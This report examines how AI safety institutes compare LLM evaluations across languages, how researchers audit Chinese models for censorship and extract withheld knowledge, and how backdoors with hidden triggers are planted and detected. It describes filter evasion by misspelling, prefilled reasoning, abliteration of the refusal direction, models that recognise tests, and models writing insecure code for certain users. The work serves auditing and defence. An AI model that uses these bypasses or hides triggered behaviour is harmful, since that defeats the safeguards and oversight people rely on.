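*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports how 400 of one model's replies to Japanese prompts were graded. The automatic grader rejected 41, and the Japanese annotators rejected the same 41 and another 40. Two institutes grading the same replies would therefore report failure rates of 10 and 20 per cent if one used the automatic grader and the other used human graders. Across the exercise, the graders usually disagreed because the model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful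 content, and the automatic grader accepted the reply because of the warning.

Some differences also came from annotators' judgments or national law, and rerunning the model can't resolve these. A French annotator thought that a reply about disabling copyright protection was detailed enough to act on, while the annotator of a similar English reply did not. The Canadian institute found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse under Canadian law. One concerned the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

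However, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to differences in the model's replies, and the rest to the graders. Attacks that hide instructions in a prompt succeeded against one of the models 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English. If a Japanese and a British institute each tested that model in their own language, they would correctly reach different conclusions about its safety.

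Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. In the July 2025 exercise, the two models used as judges disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of the tasks. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. They disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The institutes got better at avoiding needless differences. For the cyber tests of February 2025, they agreed on prompts and software in advance, which saved much of the work of reconciling results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). France even gave the British institute its internal benchmark of 13,000 prompts to run, though rival countries would be less willing to share their test questions.

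### How many institutes ran the tests

A joint report that names nine institutes may rest largely on tests run by one of them. Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in the three exercises and found that the leading institutes always ran the models as well. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks and their simulated tools for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks and scored them with its own instruments.

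Agreement among this many members is therefore weaker evidence of reproducibility than it appears. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or lacked the means to do more. Either way, a lack of permission did not keep them from doing more where the models were open.

Small models can be tested with little equipment. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a two-hour test on one laptop, in which Llama 3.1 8B responded to harmful requests in English and five other languages. An automatic grader marked 35 of 375 replies unsafe in the other languages and none of 75 in English. With only 75 English replies, the true unsafe rate in English could still be as high as about 4 per cent, and the network's experience gives reason to doubt automatic grading in Yoruba or Swahili. But an institute in Nairobi or Lagos could repeat the whole test in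 an afternoon with human graders, though it could not do so with a model the size of Kimi K3.

### China's tests

China took no part in the three exercises, so they cannot show whether rivals would agree. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) says China was left out of the network when it began. China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), CnAISDA links existing Chinese institutions and mainly represents the country abroad, and as of June 2025 it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself. It does discuss testing with others, and in July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*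 (2026).

Other Chinese bodies run the tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, probably ran the study of 15 open coding models that Loke and Casper mention. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, describes a CAICT study that sorted coding models by risk and rated two high-risk.

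Booz Allen, a US government contractor and therefore not a neutral party, tested whether Chinese coding models write less secure code for some users than for others. Three of the four Chinese models repeatedly produced exploitable flaws, especially when the user seemed to work for the US government, though none produced a backdoor. A model could pass CAICT's test and fail Booz Allen's without either tester being wrong, because CAICT's test covers misuse rather than the security of the code a model writes.

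CAISI and CAICT have also examined the same model, DeepSeek-R1. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested the full version and found that 6 per cent of its written reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". This matters to a Chinese regulator because Chinese AI rules concentrate on controlling content, but an American institute might not consider it a fault. CAISI and CAICT ran parallel tests rather than a comparison, and CAICT at first had no CAISI results to compare with its own because the Commerce Department held them back.

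American open models such as gpt-oss are as available to CAICT as DeepSeek's are to CAISI, but CAICT does not have the same access to the leading closed models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Claude Mythos. The paper recommends that the two governments exchange testing methods in regular meetings of technical experts, without negotiating limits on anyone's models.

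### What rivals would have to share

The network's experience suggests that such an exchange would have to include code, settings and transcripts as well as scores. The network's first guidance on good practice, finished in 2026, is already public and covers how to run and score tests so that the results are comparable. A Chinese institute can follow it without joining the network.

Secret questions are harder to handle, but one solution is to hash the tests as well. Before a model comes out, each institute hashes every private question together with its scoring rule and a random string that stops outsiders from guessing the content, and publishes the hashes. If the other side later disputes a result, the institute reveals some of the questions. The other side recomputes their hashes, which proves that nobody chose those questions after seeing the model's answers. It then reruns the questions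 on its own copy of the weights. Revealed questions cannot be reused in future tests.

Some test questions are too dangerous to reveal at any stage. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive material on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Rivals could therefore compare results more fully on abilities such as mathematics than on the abilities an agreement would be most likely to restrict.

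### Scientific panels

Two international panels assess AI for governments. The International AI Safety Report draws on more than 100 experts from over 30 countries. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Both synthesise existing research and do not test models themselves, so they depend on what others have been able to examine.

A sceptical member can ask a laboratory in their own country to repeat a finding about an open model. Findings about closed models often depend on the developer's own report or on tests by an institute with special access. None of the African benchmarking projects that Adan and colleagues studied recorded having access to the internals of a proprietary model or to any pre-release version.

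Rerunning a test in ten countries can expose a mistake made in one of them, but if the test itself is misleading, all ten will get the same wrong answer. This limit matters to both panels. According to Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. The network saw signs of this in July 2025, when the two agents appeared to recognise a simulation in at least seven of the English tasks. A model that recognises a benchmark in London will also recognise it in Beijing.

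## Auditing released models for state-mandated censorship

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that incites separatism or harms the nation's image. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch, as Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Outsiders therefore know roughly what the state has demanded of Chinese models and can test whether the released ones comply. This makes censorship a good test of how much open weights reveal about a government's influence on a model.

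### Where censorship can act

Suppose a user asks a Chinese chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and gets no proper answer. The training data may have contained little about the killings, because Chinese censors have spent decades removing such material from the web. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse or to recite the official position. A filter on the company's servers may have blocked the question or the answer. Or the app may have hidden an answer that the server had already sent.

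An auditor who runs the weights on her own computers bypasses the app and the server's filters, so any remaining censorship is in the weights. It may come from the training data or from post-training. She can partly separate the two by trying to get the model to state the censored facts. If it does, missing data doesn't explain the censorship.

The outer layers require a different kind of study. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, March 2025) tested five hosted services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. The team worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 sensitive queries in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and sent each one five times. They also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the services to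 compare what the servers sent with what the page displayed.

The services blocked some queries immediately, some during or after a web search, and some while the model was writing its answer. When the researchers asked Qwen who led China, the server sent a reply naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a content warning. Baidu-Chat's server sent complete answers, but the page sometimes displayed only a word or two of them.

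Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 query versions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These counts leave out replies in which the model itself declined or gave the official line, so Doubao's low count doesn't show that it answered honestly. The researchers got past the filters for every blocked query by misspelling names or asking the model to use substitute words, so the models could evidently write answers that the companies did not want to show. According to Ablove and colleagues, the open-weight versions of these models don't have these filters.

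Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *R1dacted* that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was much stricter on its official website than when they ran it locally. The local copy clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. A foreign institute that tested only the weights would therefore miss most of the refusals that website users see. If it tested only the website, it could not tell that the host was responsible for them.

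### Designing an audit

A refusal is evidence of political censorship only if the auditor can rule out other reasons for it. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of an existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something harmful. They therefore excluded prompts from their own collection if at least one of three American models flagged them as unsafe.

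Less sensitive questions help to rule out incompetence as the reason a model refuses to answer. Pan and Xu asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from censored social media events, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. They classed 30 as less sensitive, after checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, returned information about them. The Chinese models refused these 30 much less often than the rest, whereas the rates would be about the same if weak technology explained the refusals.

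The neutral set also has to be large enough. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed and 20 neutral topics unrelated to China. For 72 of the sensitive topics, or 11 per cent, the model's written reasoning contained some of the topic's keywords but its final answer contained none. This happened with none of the neutral topics, but even if their true rate were also 11 per cent, a sample of 20 would contain no such case about one time in ten (0.89^20 ≈ 0.10).

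Their better evidence is a relevance score for each answer:

relevance = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

The sensitive topics scored lower than the neutral ones, and the difference was statistically significant both for specific events and for general themes.

Asking a model the same question in several languages helps identify the cause of censorship. If the censorship came mainly from Chinese-language training data, it should be much stronger in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the gap between languages within a model was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. Training data alone therefore does not explain their results.

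An audit needs more than one run, because a model may answer a question once and refuse it the next time. Pan and Xu put each question to most models in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in random order. Filters on hosted services also vary between runs. Ablove and colleagues recorded 349 queries whose answers a service cut off at least once, but only 29 of these had their answers cut off in all five runs.

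The auditor must also count refusals, omissions and falsehoods separately. Pan and Xu counted a short reply containing a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as a refusal, and separately judged whether each answer was completely inaccurate. One Chinese model, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, and praised the government's lawful management of the internet. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

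### What the audits found

When Pan and Xu asked their questions in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused far more often than the five American ones. BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek 36, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10, while no American model refused more than 2.8 per cent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, but BaiChuan, which refused most often, did so about 8 per cent of the time, within the range of the American models.

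Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, so some of these refusals may have come from a host's filter. DeepSeek's interface certainly had a filter. When Qiu and colleagues sent it 646 prompts, it blocked four with the message "Content Exists Risk" and returned a blank reply to eight others. Those 12 cases are only 2 per cent of their topics, far below Pan and Xu's 36 per cent for DeepSeek, but the two figures measure different things. Qiu and colleagues did not include polite refusals in the 12, and their topics were broader, ranging from public health to technology.

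Naseh and colleagues discarded every prompt that R1 answered properly, so they report that it censored 100 per cent of the remaining 10,030 English prompts. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, gives a better idea of how common the censorship is. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects, and two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward, one of the least censored subjects.

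R1's explicit refusals made up 2.7 per cent of the censored replies in the large collection. In the rest, it skipped its usual reasoning and produced a stock passage favourable to Beijing. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed nearly all of this censorship. The 13 clear refusals from QwQ-32B may understate its censorship for the same reason. R1 showed no sign of censorship when the researchers asked it to summarise or translate articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. It seems to have learned to avoid direct questions on these subjects rather than the subjects themselves.

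When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it measured the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points with which the model's answers agreed. K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It scored 7 per cent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. An institute that tested it only in English would have thought it fairly free of censorship.

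| Audit | What the researchers used | Questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Programming interfaces | 145, in Chinese and English | Chinese models refused 10 to 60% in Chinese; American models at most 2.8% |
| Naseh and colleagues | Open-weight R1 and QwQ-32B; DeepSeek-V3 on Microsoft's cloud | 10,030, selected because R1 censored them | V3 censored 13%; QwQ-32B clearly refused 13 prompts |
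| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek's hosted interface | 646 sensitive topics and 20 neutral ones, in Chinese | 12 errors or blanks; 72 answers without the topic's keywords |
| CAISI | Not stated in its summary | Benchmark in four languages | K2 Thinking agreed with 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| Ablove and colleagues | Companies' websites | 80, each in three language versions | Services blocked between 14 and 186 of the 240 versions |

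The studies disagree about how much censorship appears in DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models from other companies that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Naseh and colleagues found censorship in at most 0.3 per cent of these models' replies. Qiu and colleagues cite that study for a much higher rate, but the study's own figures contradict this. However, *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest distilled model refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Party.

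The method used by Rager and colleagues may explain the difference. They start the model's reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", let it continue, and test whether it refuses each topic it names. Refused topics then become starting points for the next round. This search can find a handful of forbidden topics that a broad sample of questions would seldom touch. On an American model whose safety training data is public, the method recovered over 80 per cent of the topics its developers had trained it to refuse.

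### Recovering what a model knows

A model that refuses to discuss an event may either lack the relevant information or be withholding it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, March 2026) tests ways of telling the difference on two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and used 90 of these for the final test. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini supplied the answer key of more than 1,500 facts. The researchers kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three of 20 answers and a Google model confirmed it.

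Some of their techniques change only the text that the model receives. Putting 16 examples of truthful answers on other subjects before the question made the models more forthcoming. Much of the effect seems to have come from having any earlier conversation in the prompt, because ordinary chat also helped. The researchers also removed the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" has dodged the question and an "Unbiased AI" is about to answer it.

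Both techniques also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. Naseh and colleagues used an even simpler technique on the original R1. They began its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated them if necessary, and got full answers to 98 per cent of the prompts it had censored.

Other techniques change the network itself. One, called abliteration, looks for the direction in which a model's activations differ between harmful requests, which it refuses, and harmless ones. If *h* is the list of activations at some point in the network and *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the edit replaces *h* with

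*h*′ = *h* − (*r* · *h*) *r*.

This removes the part of *h* that points along *r* and leaves the rest unchanged. Casademunt and colleagues used copies of the models with this edit built into the weights. They also fine-tuned the models on honest answers to questions unrelated to China. Across ten pooled answers to each question, the smaller model supplied 26 per cent of the facts before fine-tuning and 73 per cent afterwards. The training examples contained none of those facts, so they must already have been stored in the model.

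Probes read the model's internal states without changing its answers. A probe is a small classifier that estimates the chance that a statement is false as

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that CAISI uses for test scores, and the training of the probe sets *w* and *b*. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on 306 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the assistant makes the same statement, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal, but the user has asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. The probe could then pick out many of the false answers about censored topics, which suggests that the models represent internally whether such an answer is true.

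A much simpler method did as well or better. The researchers showed the model its own answer as though another model had written it and asked whether the answer was accurate. The censored models judged their own answers almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did.

Abliteration, probes and direct changes to activations require the weights. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a host that offers it as a service. Examples in the prompt and questions about earlier answers work through ordinary hosted access, unless a filter blocks them. Writing the first words of the model's reply or removing the conversation format requires a host that accepts unusual input. Rager and colleagues could write the first words of replies for Claude Haiku, a closed model, because Anthropic allowed it.

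None of Casademunt and colleagues' techniques eliminated all false answers. They can also introduce new errors, since a prompt that promises an "Unbiased AI" can elicit criticism of Beijing, accurate or not. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about censored subjects and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship in R1-1776, but one of its answers wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests. GPT-4.1 compared 600 pairs of answers and judged the original R1 more accurate than R1-1776 in 58 per cent of cases when the researchers wrote the start of the original model's reasoning.

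Compressing a model may undo retraining that had removed its censorship. Rager and colleagues found that a smaller version of R1-1776 resisted censorship at full precision but again refused to discuss Party-sensitive topics after compression to 8 bits per weight. Anyone who runs a compressed copy should therefore repeat the audit on that copy.

### Political triggers in computer code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of R1 by CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity firm. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights to exclude any filters on DeepSeek's service. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. It ran each of the 6,050 combinations five times,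 for a total of 30,250 runs per model.

When the prompt gave no description, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 per cent. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though the two figures give 43 per cent. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some of these cases its reasoning contained a detailed plan for the program, but it still refused. No host was involved, so the refusals must have come from the weights.

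The evidence on insecure code is weaker. Each description received 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the baseline also used 250, the difference of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard errors. That would be fair evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, so a few gaps that large would probably occur by chance. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but does not say how it corrected for the number of comparisons. A language model graded the code. In a sample of 85 cases, it agreed with a human 91 per cent of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

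Booz Allen found that Chinese coding models wrote less secure code for users who seemed to work for the US government. This is related evidence, but it does not replicate the Tibet result. A replication could settle on the Tibet description in advance and add a politically neutral place, such as Nepal, which CrowdStrike's list lacks. It would need about 400 answers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point difference.

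The effect, if real, may be unintended. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Its suggested explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association also affected the code it writes.

Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 reasoning examples and trained a small Qwen model on the result. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other Chinese political subjects that the examples had not covered, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. A developer can therefore comply with a censorship rule with few examples and little loss of ability, but may not be able to confine the censorship to the intended subjects. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek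 for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

The stock answers about Taiwan are much more likely to be deliberate, since the law requires something like them. ChatGLM, which had the fewest refusals of the Chinese models Pan and Xu tested, predated the 2023 rules. But it also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot show that the rules caused the difference. An auditor can learn from the weights how a model behaves, but needs other evidence to learn what its developers intended.

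### Censorship in American models

Models from outside China may also absorb the results of Chinese censorship, even if nobody at the company intends it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, argues from six studies that governments' control of the media already affects models through their training data. The researchers could test part of this by experiment because one of the models they studied, Meta's Llama 2 13B, had open weights. It had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, so they trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy.

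The researchers could not retrain the closed models, so they compared each model's answers in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88 per cent of the time for Claude Opus, 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The closed models also completed distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and nearly 10 per cent of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text. Messing, one of the authors, later found that newer models completed these phrases even more often.

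Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, tested ten commercial models, nearly all American, for refusals. Osmonbekov reports that the models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism when the target was in a country that restricts such speech, and 14 per cent when the target was in a freer country. The Board ran the tests in Australia, where the restrictive laws don't apply. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, also refused all five about Xi. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no political requests, so developers can evidently avoid these refusals.

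These findings mean that an American model is not a neutral standard, though they don't make American and Chinese models equivalent. The American models hardly ever refused Pan and Xu's questions, and neither the *Nature* paper nor the Board's report shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated an American model. Still, a Chinese institute could reasonably object to the answer key of Casademunt and colleagues, which came from an OpenAI model and passed a check by a Google one. It would find a count of refusals harder to dispute.

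### Using the same methods for safety rules

The methods used in these audits would also work for verifying some AI safety rules, although no government is likely to negotiate over censorship of topics such as Tiananmen Square in an AI agreement. For example, a state could check compliance with a ban on open models that help make pathogens by sending a model a mix of dangerous and harmless biology requests in several languages and counting the refusals.

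An inspector could learn little from a high refusal rate about whether the model had the dangerous knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking withheld most of the facts that it gave after fine-tuning. A model that refuses every question about pathogens might likewise give useful answers after a little retraining. The inspector would have to try to extract the knowledge, and even if she failed, she could not be sure that it was absent.

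Censorship auditors also have the advantage of knowing what to look for. The censored events are in history books and China's rules are public, so auditors can choose the subjects and check the answers. A dangerous capability, by contrast, may be one that nobody has thought to test for. Deliberately hidden triggers are even harder to find, because whoever planted one would avoid an easily guessed word such as "Tibet".

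## Searching the weights for hidden triggers

A developer can train a model to behave normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, and then to do something else, such as write code with a security hole. Researchers call this a backdoor, and the word or phrase is its hidden trigger. A state that suspected a rival of planting a backdoor would want to know whether it could use the full set of weights to show that the model has no hidden behaviour.

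Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as one with two patterns of behaviour. If *T* is the trigger, the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* is

*p*θ(*y* | *x*) = *p*t(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains *T*, and *p*b(*y* | *x*) if it does not,

where *p*b is the model's baseline behaviour and *p*t is the behaviour the attacker wants. The weights θ contain both. The inspector has θ but knows neither *T* nor *p*t, and she doesn't know whether they exist.

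A download can also contain ordinary malware, which runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a familiar problem for malware scanners. Those scanners look for harmful code, so they won't find a trigger that exists only in the weights.

### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

Suppose a tester draws her inputs at random from some large collection, and a fraction *p* of the collection contains the trigger. The chance that *n* independent tests all miss it is

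(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the trigger appears in one input in a million, 100,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance (0.999999^100,000) of missing it. An inspector would need about three million tests for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. She would also have to recognise the result, and one insecure program among three million answers looks like an ordinary mistake.

Even this calculation overstates the tester's chances of finding the trigger, because the attacker chooses it. He can pick a string that nobody would type by accident. Then *p* is zero for any test set she is likely to collect, and she misses the trigger however many tests she runs. Trying every possible string would take too long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many current models exceed, there are about 3 × 10^22 strings of five tokens. At a billion tests a second, she would need about a million years.

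In practice, a trigger may work even when only part of it is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried parts of it. In the smallest, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the hidden behaviour about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion weights often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. Where one token is enough, a tester can try every token in the vocabulary. But an attacker can also use a topic or a turn in the conversation as the trigger, which leaves no fixed string to find.

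### The theoretical limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known proof that inspection can fail. The proof concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of customers, but it learns little from this about inputs that are rare among them. The company could keep a secret method of changing an application very slightly so that the model always approves it.

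Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the altered classifier from an honestly trained one. Trying every input, for example, doesn't count as efficient, because its running time grows extremely quickly with the size of the classifier. They prove separate results for an examiner who can only query the classifier and for one who has the weights.

If secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security assumes, an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that queries cannot detect. An examiner without the secret key could not feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ.

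The result for an examiner with the weights is stronger but much narrower. Even if she also has the training data, no efficient algorithm can tell her whether the classifier has a backdoor. However, the proof covers only two simple training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer. It also assumes that computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or find certain patterns planted in random data. Cryptographers widely believe this, but nobody has proved it.

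Neither of the two methods produces anything like a large language model, which has dozens of layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, mention a 2024 extension to a class of language models but describe it as far from practical. The extension relies on scrambling a program so that reading the code reveals little more than running it, which takes a great deal of computation. The proof also requires models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs, which a normal developer has no reason to include. Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers deeper networks, but only if the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and developers don't build language models that way.

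If its assumptions hold, the theory rules out an efficient scanner that works on every neural network. But nobody has proved that DeepSeek could hide a trigger in V4 Pro from every feasible inspection. A scanner might still work on the kinds of language models that companies train, and only experiments can show how well.

### What the detectors found

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on this problem called TrojAI, starting in 2020. Test teams from NIST and other institutions planted triggers in models and ran the competitors' detectors on a set of models that the competitors could not see. The detectors therefore had to work on models that someone else had prepared, as a government's detector would have to on a foreign model.

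*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has others for comparison, but in large models the traces of a trigger become too faint. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It takes far more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, because they think the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make the traditional methods infeasible. The TrojAI programme ended before DeepSeek released R1, so its tests did not include the Chinese reasoning models that now worry US officials.

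Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on IARPA's report, and it avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Models with backdoors tend to have memorised the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, and often reproduce them, trigger included. The scanner then picks out strings that recur in this text, puts each in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

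- The network processes the string largely separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes less varied. One measure of variety is entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 3 bits for a model choosing evenly among eight answers and 0 for a model that always gives the same one.
- The output differs sharply from the model's output without the string.

The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect, but it assumes that the attacker planted the trigger by fine-tuning the model on examples and that the model will leak some of them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88 per cent) backdoored to give a fixed reply, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Where the trigger made the model write insecure code, which varies from answer to answer, the scanner reconstructed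 a working trigger in most of the six models tested.

Those are good results, but the Microsoft team had planted the backdoors itself, in models with at most 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. Zero false alarms in 13 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 per cent. That uncertainty matters less than it would for other detectors, because the scanner produces candidate triggers that anyone with the weights can test by typing them in.

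A later paper, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), casts some doubt on the assumption about leaks. It describes a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write freely 512 times, only one of the texts was related to the backdoor. They did not repeat Microsoft's full procedure, with its special formatting and many settings, so this isn't a failed replication. But it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning leaks less readily than a fixed phrase. The researchers' own method found only text close to the trigger, which was about Harry Potter but lacked the obsession.

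Weight analysis has also improved since TrojAI, at least on small models. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and compares that change with the changes in clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study. It also flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A correction removed both false alarms, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that run. For Qwen, the researchers set the threshold for flagging a model using a single clean model.

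An inspector of a rival's model would rarely have clean models trained by the same recipe for comparison. If the rival planted the trigger before releasing its first version, the inspector would also have no clean original to compare with.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*. They argue that a defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, because every model has countless harmless switches. For example, starting a prompt with a request for a reply in Spanish changes everything that follows. A search for switches in general would therefore produce many false positives.

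Researchers trained a few hundred backdoored models and reported trigger searches on six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Two common kinds of search never recovered the planted trigger, even when the researchers knew the attack's aim, such as making the model stop refusing harmful requests. These searches kept finding other strings with the same effect, because the models had become easy to manipulate in general. A third method, which measures how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42 per cent of the time.

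| Detector | What it assumes | Success | False alarms | Who prepared the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Trigger planted by fine-tuning; model leaks the examples | 36 of 41 (fixed reply); most of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 clean models | The same team |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Clean models available for comparison | Every backdoor in the study | 2 of 6 clean models under a new recipe; 0 of 6 after correction | The same team |
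| Hughes and colleagues | Examiner knows the attack's aim | Trigger recovered 42% of the time at best | No single rate; many other strings had the same effect | The same team |

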